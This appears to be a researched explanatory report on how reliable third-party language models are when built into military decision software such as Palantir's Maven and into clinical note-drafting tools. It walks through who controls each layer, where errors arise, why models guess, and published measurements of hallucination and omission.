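# Reliability of third-party large language models in military and medical decision software

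## What does it mean to build another company's language model into military or medical software?

A large language model produces text by predicting what comes next from the text before it. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train such models on very large amounts of writing and sell access to them. Many vendors that supply software to armed forces and hospitals have no model of their own. They take one from a developer, connect it to the customer's records, write instructions for it and display its output to an analyst or a doctor. The product carries the vendor's name, but the vendor did not make the model, and the developer may later change it.

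The best-known military case is the Maven Smart System, which the American data-analysis company Palantir builds and the US military uses to organise intelligence and plan operations. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar and documents. The version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A user can pick an object on the map, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach by time, distance and fuel, order a strike and watch the result. Users access the language model through a separate layer, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), where they can ask questions about documents they have uploaded, set up assistants that draw on their organisation's information, and build small functions without writing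 code. Those tools used Anthropic's Claude until the Pentagon stopped using the company's products, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* confirms.

Hospital products of the same kind can draft the note a doctor must write after each visit. Nuance, a Microsoft subsidiary, announced one in March 2023 that used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The software records and transcribes the conversation in the consulting room, and the model uses the transcript to draft a note for the doctor to correct and sign. Other hospital tools answer a clinician's typed questions using guidelines or the patient's record.

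### Who controls what

Six parties stand between the model's training and the person its output affects. One company can fill two of these roles, as Microsoft does in the hospital example.

| Party | In Maven | In the note-drafting tool | What it sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Anthropic, until 2026 | OpenAI | The training data and its own tests; on a closed network, none of the users' questions | The model itself, what it refuses, the terms of use |
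| Cloud host | Amazon Web Services, by one account | Microsoft | The running of the machines, and as much of the data as contract and encryption allow | Which models it offers, and when it installs a new version |
| Platform vendor | Palantir | Microsoft, through Nuance | The surrounding software: data feeds, instructions, search, checks, display | All of that, and often the choice of model |
| Deploying organisation | A military command | A hospital | Its own data and the finished output | Who has access, for which tasks, under what rules of review |
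| User | An analyst or officer | A doctor | The draft, and the source if they open it | The draft, before it goes further |
| Person affected | Anyone at or near a target | The patient | In war, nothing; a patient can usually read the note | In war, nothing; a patient can ask for a correction |

Anthropic argued before a federal appeals court in 2026 that once Claude is deployed on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot see it, has no technical means of interfering with it and has no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company added that the Pentagon can test a model before using it. An update needs approval from both the government and the cloud provider, according to the summary of an earlier filing in LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026); the summary's identification of the provider as Amazon is an inference. Anthropic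 had good reason to play down its own power because it was fighting the government in court, but its claim is consistent with how a closed network works.

The developer also keeps more influence than the phrase "no kill switch" suggests. Before delivery, it determines what the model does well, what it does badly and what it declines to do. Anthropic built a separate line of models for national security customers, which its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* presents as a response to their feedback. Test results for the public Claude therefore may not hold for the model the analysts had. The developer also writes the terms of use. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that Anthropic's terms let the Defense Department analyse foreign intelligence with Claude and required humans to make any decision on a military target. But the developer cannot check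 whether the customer follows such a term if it cannot see the questions users ask the model.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of a television interview that the company does not make AI models. Palantir's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors, says it sells "secure connectivity to third-party-provided large language models", together with tools for building on them and evaluating the results. Another Palantir product, Apollo, delivers upgrades to the company's platforms every day. Such a vendor can alter what users read without changing the model, by rewording the model's instructions or changing which documents it receives.

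Responsibility for the finished system can be split between the customer and a contractor. In the US military, the government owns the Maven platform, a contractor operates it, and the data belongs to the Defense Department, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. NATO has also bought Maven. Louis Mosley, Palantir's head for Britain and Europe, says that customers have full operational control, that neither Palantir nor the US government can switch the system off remotely, and that the customer decides whether Palantir's staff help run it. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia* reports, however, that the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying Maven because he found it unthinkable that a private company's employees should have access to a national military database.

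The choice of model can also differ within one product. In March 2026 a Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*, that his service would not use Claude. Other parts of the department went on using it for months, so two people who both worked in Maven that spring may have used different models, or one of them may have had no model at all. Sankar says in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that the users who build applications choose among them. Assessing the reliability of "Maven's AI" therefore requires knowing which model was used, in which application and on which date.

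### Where the model runs

What this involves depends largely on where the model runs. In the simplest arrangement, the product sends text over a network to computers run by the developer or a cloud company, and receives text back. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, never leave those computers. Hospital products commonly work this way. The buyer needs no special hardware and gets improvements automatically, but this also means the model can change without any action by the buyer. Patient data also leaves the hospital, which is why US privacy law requires a hospital to sign an agreement with any company that handles patient data on its behalf.

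Software on a classified network cannot reach a model hosted outside it, so the developer and the host place a copy of the model inside. Palantir and Anthropic announced such an arrangement for Claude in November 2024. A hospital group can ask for a similar arrangement on a private part of a cloud. The buyer then controls what goes in and out and when a new version arrives, but the developer still owns the model, and the buyer usually has no right to retrain it or move it elsewhere. Classified networks also offer fewer models. CSIS notes that Palantir's commercial customers can browse a catalogue of models, whereas few models had been cleared for classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described the department as having been "single-threaded on one vendor".

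The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model computes with, for download. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* explains, in connection with Nemotron, that anyone can then host and control the model without going through the developer's service. Google released MedGemma, a model for developers of medical software, in this form in 2025. The buyer can keep such a model unchanged permanently, retrain it on its own records, or run it on a machine with no outside connection. The buyer also takes on the work that a host would otherwise do, including security. A hospital that has the weights still cannot read from them why the model left a drug out of a summary.

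### Why vendors buy a general model

Maven contains both purpose-built AI and AI bought ready-made. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles the US government's satellite imagery, was responsible for producing Maven's image-recognition models. CSIS explains that developers often train such systems on material from one field to do one job, while language models learn from web pages, books, computer code and much else. This split makes sense because correctly labelled overhead pictures of military vehicles are scarce outside governments, while written English is plentiful. A model that has learned to summarise a news article can also make a decent attempt at an intelligence report or a discharge letter.

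One bought model can also do many jobs. In Maven, the same kind of model answers questions about uploaded documents, suggests courses of action and looks up the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. A vendor would need examples of each job to train a separate system for it, and few software companies or hospitals could pay for the computing power and specialist staff needed to train a general model from scratch. Buying also lets a vendor choose between models and switch later. Michael pointed out that the leading models have different strengths, and Stan reports Sankar's view that this ability to choose and switch has driven Palantir's commercial growth.

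The vendor gets a model that is less suited to the task, because a general model is not designed around the particular errors that can occur in a medication list or a target file. Someone further down the supply chain therefore has to find out whether it is good enough for the job.

### How widely the products are in use

Maven began in 2017 as a programme for labelling drone imagery and has since spread across the US military. Defense News' *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024) describes a $480 million contract meant to serve thousands of users at five regional and functional commands. The Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to $1.3 billion in May 2025, and in March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, which brings stable long-term funding, according to The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir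 AI as core US military system*. By then every combatant command was using it, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports. On 1 October 2026 a new licence opened it to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves, and some 5,500 Marines had used it in one month that summer, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

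The total number of users is less certain, and "tens of thousands" is the most exact description that is safe today. CSIS infers a figure of roughly 80,000 from a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. That claim is hard to reconcile with Palantir's own earlier figures. At that rate, Maven would have had about 5,000 users in May 2024 and 10,000 that November, but Sankar told Congress during 2024 that it had "tens of thousands".

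The number of accounts does not show how many people rely on a language model. Many people use Maven for the map, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, lists logistics, force readiness and budgeting among its newer uses (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*). Terrill's report gives a better hint of the dependence on machine reading, citing defence officials' figure of about 6 million pages of text a day. Reading that much would take 12,500 people, each reading a page a minute for eight hours. The officials did not say how much of the text goes through a language model and how much the software only indexes for search, but people plainly read only a small part of it in the original.

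Medicine has no single language-model product whose use can be counted. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, 66% of US physicians said they used some form of AI in their work, up from 38% the year before. The question also covered tools that contain no language model, and two years is a long time in this market, so the figure is only a rough minimum. There is a firmer minimum for note-drafting software, which about 7,000 physicians at The Permanente Medical Group in California used in some 2.5 million patient visits between late 2023 and the end of 2024, according to the group.

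### What counts as an error, and whose

A hallucination is output stated as fact that is false or has no support in the material the model was given, such as a draft note that records an allergy the patient never mentioned. An omission is a failure to report something in the source that the decision depends on. For example, a summary of forty intelligence reports might leave out the one that mentions that a warehouse now houses a clinic, and every sentence in the summary could still be true. Omissions are harder to find than hallucinations because there is no suspect sentence to check. The reader has to go back to the forty reports, which is the work the software was meant to save.

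Both products are decision-support software, which informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, describes Claude as something like a chatbot on top of existing software, with no connection to any weapon. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that people who knew the system told the BBC that staff fed data from satellite images and drone footage into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. They also said officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. A model with no connection to a weapon can therefore still write the brief on which a commander bases a decision.

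Military or medical software built on another company's language model must be reliable as well as accurate. Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right, while reliability means being right consistently, across different kinds of case and over time. Suppose a tool summarises 97% of reports correctly, but one report in ten is a translation and all the errors fall there. The tool is then wrong on 30% of translated reports and right on all the others. An analyst who works only with translated reports gets a correct summary 70% of the time, and couldn't tell this from the overall figure.

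Testers also need to repeat questions, because a language model can give different answers to the same one. Suppose a tester asks two tools each of a hundred questions ten times, and both tools average 90% correct. The first fails on the same ten questions every time. The second has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any question at each attempt, so its chance of getting a given question right all ten times is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. A hospital could learn not to use the first tool for the ten questions it gets wrong, but it couldn't avoid the second tool's errors this way because they could occur on any question. A new version of the model can change either pattern, so a good test result may not hold after an update.

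Errors in Maven are also hard to attribute. Its image-recognition models, which are not language models, find objects in video and satellite pictures and draw yellow boxes around them on the user's screen. If one of these models labels a bus as a missile launcher, no language model has failed. The error may not come from AI at all if, for example, a database lists a building under a use that ended years ago. Reports that an attack "used Maven" are therefore weak evidence about Claude or its successors. CBS News could not verify whether Claude played any part in the strike on a girls' school in Iran.

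However, the two kinds of system do feed one another. Palantir has demonstrated AIP assistants that take in object detections and answer questions about them in plain language. A false detection can then reappear as a fluent sentence in a summary, without the yellow box that would show the reader it began as a guess about an image. By the definition above, that sentence is a hallucination because it is false, even though the language model accurately repeated its input.

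## Where do errors arise in such a system?

A doctor asks the hospital's software for a discharge summary, the letter that tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines to continue. An intelligence analyst asks military software for a file that proposes a building as a target, with the evidence for what it contains and who uses it. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) lists artillery target selection among the tasks that governments and companies have proposed for AI decision-support software. Both requests go through roughly the same seven steps, and the model writes its text only at the fifth. The patient and the building below are made up.

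### From the request to the screen

The software first selects the records that belong to the case. The patient, a woman of 71 with lung disease, has two entries in the hospital's system because a receptionist once misspelt her surname. The software opens one, but her penicillin allergy is recorded in the other. For the target file, it opens a six-year-old database entry that lists the building as a militia's storehouse. The deploying organisation is best placed to prevent both errors, by merging duplicate patient records and keeping its database entries current. Probasco and colleagues want commanders to ask how often the data behind such a system is updated.

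The next step converts any speech and scans into text. The doctor dictated "fifteen milligrams" of prednisolone, a steroid, but the transcript lists 50. In an intercepted phone call, a man speaking a regional dialect mentions "the lads", which is translated as "the fighters". Probasco and colleagues similarly warn that software tuned to one dialect of Arabic does not reliably measure public mood across the whole Middle East. The platform vendor could have caught the transcription and translation errors by testing on recordings from real wards and intercepts, if the customer had supplied them.

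The third place errors arise is retrieval, where the software searches the selected records and gives the model the passages it finds. A pharmacist's note from the fourth day stopped one of the patient's medicines, but the search misses it because the note uses the brand name and the search used the generic one. A recent report that a clinic has moved into the storehouse gives only the street address, so a search for the building's name misses it. The model receives neither document, so its output omits both facts. The vendor built the search and could have indexed drugs under all their names and buildings by their coordinates.

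The software then combines the vendor's instructions, the retrieved passages and the user's request into the prompt, the complete text sent to the model. The vendor's instructions for discharge summaries tell the model to fill in every heading, including "follow-up appointment", although nobody has booked one. In the target file, the software strips the dates from the passages to save space, so a report from six years ago looks like one from yesterday. The vendor is responsible for both faults. Text that an adversary has planted in a retrieved document can also mislead the model, because it receives instructions and evidence as one continuous text.

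Errors can arise when the model writes its output. In a patient's letter, it may put "in six weeks" under "follow-up appointment", as many such letters do, when nothing in the record supports it. In a target file, it may write that three independent sources confirm a building's use as a storehouse, when two of the three reports only repeat the first. The model can also misstate what a source says. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) had physicians mark up what models wrote about published case records, and one answer misreported an irregular pulse among the emergency department's findings. The model developer has the most influence over errors at this stage, because it can train a model to leave a gap where it has no evidence.

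Automatic checks follow. A rule compares the prednisolone dose with the permitted maximum, and 50 milligrams passes because some patients need that much. A second language model searches for support for the word "storehouse", finds the old database entry and approves the sentence. The vendor could have compared the dose with what the nurses gave and made the second check reject any entry older than a set age.

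The display is the last place where errors can arise. The panel on the doctor's screen fits only ten medicines, so the eleventh is out of view. The analyst's map shows a red "militia storehouse" label, but the analyst has to click to see the sources. The vendor designed the screen too, though a hospital or command that tested it before buying could have demanded a better one.

In this example, the vendor is best placed to act at five of the seven steps, and the developer at one. These counts don't measure how often each error happens in practice. But most of these errors would have reached the screen even if the model had made no mistakes in using the input it was given.

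### Why a model guesses instead of leaving a gap

The appointment "in six weeks" is the strangest of these errors, because the model could easily have left the line blank. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes such guesses to the two stages of a model's training.

The first stage is the training in next-word prediction. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn it. Birthdays follow none. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier job of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, using a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors. Any language model can do the sorting, if one counts as valid every statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. They then prove that

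error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

Here V/E is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which is only 1/364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities deviate from the training text, and the first stage of training pushes it towards zero. If a sorter does no better than a coin toss on some kind of fact, its 50% error rate implies that nearly everything the model writes about such facts will be wrong.

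As a rule of thumb from the proof, a model's error rate on facts without a pattern should be at least about the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes. This is because the number of facts that occur once indicates how many similar facts are missing from the text. A patient's dose last Tuesday or the current tenant of a particular building is normally not in any training text, so the model can either copy it from the prompt or produce something that sounds right.

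This proof covers only the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, so the second stage could in principle teach a model to decline to answer when unsure. They argue that it often doesn't because of how developers and researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance whenever p is above zero. Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

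A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let a wrong answer cost t/(1−t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. With t at 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3, and at 0.9 it costs 9. A doctor who would rather see a blank than a dose the software is less than 90% sure of is asking for the last of these.

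OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. The older model has the higher accuracy, but if each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −51 over a hundred questions and the newer model −4. Both scores are lower than the 0 a program would get by declining every question.

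Telling a model how heavily wrong answers are penalized helps, but not enough. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with the scoring rule stated in each question. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero. The study also had each model answer twice and withhold the answer when the two disagreed. Without a stated scoring rule, this reduced every model's errors but also its right answers, which fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini. A developer that chose methods by accuracy alone would therefore reject this safeguard, even though a hospital would want it.

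Models differ widely in how often they guess. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models were asked about made-up species of microbe and were explicitly told they could answer "NA". They invented an answer 33.6% of the time overall, with individual models ranging from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5 recognised 97.5% of the fakes, yet it was one of the four models that scored below zero on SimpleQA under the heavier penalties. A model can probably spot a made-up name more easily than a gap in its knowledge of something real. A vendor therefore has to test a model on the kind of fact its own product handles, and neither of these tests involved reading a patient's record.

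The grading argument proves that an incentive to guess exists, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in today's models comes from that incentive. Three of the 2025 paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and blaming the field's shared tests is convenient for a developer, even though it is free to train its models for other goals. Retrieval helps in many studies, but Kalai and colleagues note that the same grading still rewards a guess when the search finds no confident answer.

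### Invented errors and inherited ones

The six-week appointment originated in the model, since nothing in the prompt supported it. The errors about the 50 milligrams and the militia storehouse were already in the transcript and the database, and the model reproduced them. To tell the two kinds of error apart, an investigator has to compare the output with the prompt. If the prompt supports a false sentence, the error arose in an earlier step. This only works if somebody has kept the exact prompt, which the vendor's software assembles and the doctor may never see.

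Repeating the request can also help show whether the model invented an error or inherited it from a data source. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes answers that a model makes up without knowledge as arbitrary and often inconsistent between runs. When Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. A stale database entry tends to produce the same wrong answer every time. Asking twice and withholding answers that disagree can therefore catch many invented errors, but it misses inherited ones. Consistent answers don't prove that an error was inherited, because a model might invent a phrase as common as "in six weeks" on every run.

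Errors can also come from a model's training text. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that this text contains mistakes and outdated statements and stops at a fixed date. A model may therefore recommend a dose that was standard when its training ended but that doctors have since abandoned. The vendor can put the current guideline in the prompt, but this may not correct the error. Kim and colleagues suggest, based on tests of models that are now old, that retrieval helps less when a model struggles to reconcile the retrieved text with what it learned in training.

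The distinction matters most for deciding which errors a better model would fix. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", partly because language models process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and got it right. Better models can remove errors like that, and better training can reduce guessing. Neither corrects the false entry for the storehouse, and a model that copies its sources more faithfully will repeat that entry more reliably. Stale data may also explain the strike on the girls' school at Minab in Iran.

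### How errors accumulate from stage to stage

The system has six stages, not counting the automatic checks, which are meant to remove errors. Suppose that each stage is right 98% of the time, that errors at different stages are independent, and that no later stage repairs an earlier mistake. The chance that all six are right is then 0.98^6, or about 88.6%, so roughly one document in nine contains an error. For the whole document to be right 98% of the time, each stage would have to be right about 99.7% of the time. The 98% figure for each stage is an illustration, and real accuracy will differ from it and vary between stages.

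Failures at different stages are seldom independent, because a case that is hard at one stage is often hard at others. The records of a patient with twenty years of history and fourteen medicines are harder to search, summarise and fit on a screen. Errors therefore cluster in the same documents, and more of the other documents are entirely correct. Suppose each of the six stages fails on 2% of cases. Then 98% of documents would be correct if the failures all fell on the same cases, about 89% if they were independent, and 88% if they never coincided. Assuming independence therefore gives an average close to the worst case, but it doesn't account for the most complicated patients getting most of the errors.

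The result can also fall below 88% if the vendor tested each stage on clean data and the data from real hospital wards or intercepted communications is messier. Each stage would then fall short of 98%.

Automatic checks are less effective when their errors are correlated with those in the draft. If 11.4% of documents are wrong and a check catches nine in ten of them, regardless of the type of error, about 1.1% get through. But a check that relies on the same model or records as the draft will tend to miss the errors the draft contains, as the second model did with the storehouse. If it catches only half, 5.7% get through. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that language models sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. A check against a separate source, such as the pharmacy's own list of what it dispensed, is more likely to catch the wrong dose.

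## How often do language models err in clinical work?

Published hallucination rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 range from 1.6% to 65%. The 1.6% rate, which probably comes from OpenAI itself, is for answers to medical questions when the model reasons for longer. ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI's GPT-5 answer health questions?* compares this with 15.8% for the older GPT-4o. The 65% rate comes from cases in which researchers had planted a false detail.

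Both rates can be right because they have different denominators. A researcher can report the share of sentences that are false, the share of documents that contain at least one error, or the share of planted falsehoods that the model accepted. A hospital that compares two products on their "hallucination rate" without checking the denominators could easily buy the worse one.

Reported hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of such summaries. It also cites a review of 30 of these studies, of which only two tested the model on data from another institution or population and only one analysed the risk to patients. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviews 71 studies in which people judged a model's answers about health. The panels usually had five members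 or fewer. Many teams wrote their own scoring scheme, so judges in two studies that both report "accuracy" may have answered different questions.

A simple count also treats all errors alike. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out that an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol each count once, although a clinician who acted on them would do very different things.

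### From false sentences to faulty notes

Suppose that 1.5% of the sentences in a tool's draft notes are false, that each note has 30 sentences, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all 30 sentences are right is 0.985^30, or about 64%, so about 36% of notes contain at least one error. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about seven drafts with errors.

At a 1.5% error rate, the average note has 0.45 errors, but the share of notes with at least one error depends on how the errors are distributed. If no note had more than one, 45% of notes would be faulty, while if errors always came in threes, only 15% would be. Independent errors would make about 36% of notes faulty. Since errors cluster in hard cases, the true share is probably lower than that.

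The made-up figures are close to real ones. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write notes from 25 mock primary-care consultations under 18 set-ups, which produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences. Two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found 191 hallucinated sentences, or 1.47%. The average note had 29 sentences, so if the errors were independent, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. The share can't be higher than about 42%, because 191 hallucinated sentences can appear in at most 191 of the 450 notes.

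The doctors classed 84 of the 191 hallucinations as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note that sets out the next steps for colleagues and patients. Of all 191 hallucinations, 43% were fabrications and 30% were negations, in which the note contradicted something said in the consultation.

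GPT-4 also left out relevant statements about nine times as often as it made statements up, with 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations per note. The omission rate, 3.45%, is only a little more than twice the hallucination rate because Asgari and colleagues divided omissions by the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts and hallucinations by the sentences in the notes. A smaller share of the omissions were major (17%, against 44% of the hallucinations), but the notes still had 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations, so a low hallucination rate advertised by a vendor may cover less than a quarter of the serious errors.

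These totals combine results from good and bad set-ups. With the same model and the same 25 consultations, one set of instructions led to 3 hallucinations, while a set-up that had the model extract a list of facts before writing led to 54. A buyer who knows only that a product uses GPT-4 therefore knows little about its error rate. Asgari's team was also testing the instructions for its own product, which gave it a reason to want good results. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model would probably write better notes, but a hospital should measure whether it does.

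### Words that nobody spoke

Asgari and colleagues compared the notes with transcripts, so a sentence that repeated a mistake in the transcript would have counted as correct. Their comparison therefore leaves out speech recognition errors, which include the best-known clinical case of invented text.

Whisper is a speech-to-text model that OpenAI released in 2022. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested it in 2023 on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcribed segments contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these fabrications, 38% had harmful content, such as violence added to an innocent remark. They were more likely in recordings with long pauses, which is a concern for clinical use because old and ill patients may pause more often.

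When the Associated Press reported on Whisper's hallucinations in October 2024, some 30,000 clinicians in about 40 health systems were using a note-writing tool that Nabla had built on the model. OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in high-risk settings. Nabla said it had adapted the model to medical language, knew it could hallucinate, and was working on the problem. But Nabla's tool erased the original recording, so doctors could not use it to check a sentence they doubted.

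OpenAI released newer speech models in March 2025 and reported lower word error rates than Whisper's. Word error rate averages over every word, so a model with a low rate may still occasionally invent a sentence. With any speech model, a hospital can reduce this risk by having the vendor keep the recording until the doctor has signed the note.

### False details in the input

A model can inherit an error from its input, such as a wrong transcript. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to such errors. They wrote 300 short case descriptions, each with one invented laboratory test, physical sign or illness, and had physicians validate them. They collected 5,400 answers from six models and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. The models did so in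 66% of cases on average. An instruction designed to reduce hallucinations lowered this to 44%. GPT-4o did best, at 53% without the instruction and 23% with it. Making the models always choose their most probable words did not significantly reduce the rate.

Those models are now old, but a newer one did no better without a cautionary instruction. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test with GPT-5, which adopted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs. Adding a single cautionary instruction reduced the rate to 7.67%. GPT-5 could evidently detect most of the planted details, but it didn't check for them unless the prompt told it to.

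Every case in the test contained a misleading detail, so the 65% is not GPT-5's error rate across all clinical answers. If, for illustration, one referral letter in a hundred contained such a detail, GPT-5 would build on it in about 0.65% of all letters, or less than 0.08% with the cautionary instruction. A hospital would have to look in its own records for the real proportion, which may be high where staff copy old notes forward.

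The group's next study, *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Two physicians took real hospital discharge notes and added one false recommendation to each, such as cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed gullet. The researchers also collected 140 examples of misinformation from online forums and added simulated cases. They then used 3.4 million prompts to ask 20 models to identify incorrect medical content. (Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives nine models and just over a million prompts.) The models accepted the false claim in nearly a third of the neutrally worded prompts.

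Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that models accepted 46.1% of the false recommendations in discharge notes but only 8.9% of those from Reddit. Models were more likely to accept a claim when told that a senior clinician had confirmed it. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. This is a problem for hospital software, which routinely reads formal clinical prose. The prompts also asked the models to look for mistakes, which users don't normally do when asking for a summary.

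*Large language models and misinformation*, a *Lancet* comment available through the University of Nebraska Medical Center, notes that models retrained on medical text did consistently worse than general ones in this study. Kim and colleagues had found something similar in an earlier test of medical hallucination, where recent general models had high baseline resistance and medical models often had low baseline resistance.

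These results don't show that medical training makes models less reliable, because the models also differed in age. The medical models in Kim's test included Meditron and Med-Alpaca, both from 2023, while the general ones included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025. Size probably matters too. In the *Lancet Digital Health* study, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, or weights, accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. A "medical" model may be a small, old model retrained on medical text, so a hospital shouldn't treat the label as evidence of reliability.

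Models also comply with requests that make no sense. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five leading models requests that misrepresented the relationship between equivalent drugs. The models complied with up to 100% of these requests, although they had the knowledge to identify the mistake. After better instructions and further training, they refused nearly all of them.

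Missing data can have the same effect as false data. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University asked Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini about medical images without providing them. The models invented a diagnosis in 18% of cases, drawing on assumptions about the patient's demographic group (Sapio, 2026, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*). This problem could arise in a hospital when a scan fails to load.

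### Advice that could harm a patient

A model can describe a patient's record perfectly and still recommend the wrong treatment. The most thorough test of advice is NOHARM, which a team led from Stanford and Harvard presented in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025). The team started with real written questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, and altered details to conceal the patients' identities. They kept 100 cases from ten specialties. For each case, three physicians rated the benefit and harm of taking or omitting a long list of possible actions (4,249 across all cases). An error counted as severe only if all three agreed that it was.

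One study tested 20 language models and four clinical products that use retrieval, most of them in May and June 2026. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a test that the patient needed.

The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. This adviser had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. The worst model had that potential in about two-thirds as many cases, and the best system in about one-twelfth as many. Even a mediocre model might be an improvement for a patient who would otherwise wait months to see a specialist, but it might not be for one who would see the specialist the next day.

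Several features of the scoring make the error rates look higher than they would be in practice. The language model that checked each answer against the list of actions often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might take for granted. The rates also assume that the doctor follows the advice as though it were complete. However, the grader agreed closely with physicians, scoring above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Language models that act as judges don't always agree so well with one another. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which agreement between different models' absolute scores was about 0.042, which is close to none.

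The four clinical products had the lowest error rates, with no significant differences among them. These companies had built search and instructions around a model rather than retraining one on medical text, so the result doesn't conflict with the poor results of specialised models. Wu and colleagues also typed about a tenth of the benchmark into a range of clinical products by hand, as a doctor would. Wherever they could compare the two methods, the product did worse by hand than through the direct connection that researchers normally use. The two rounds took place at different times, which may explain some of the gap.

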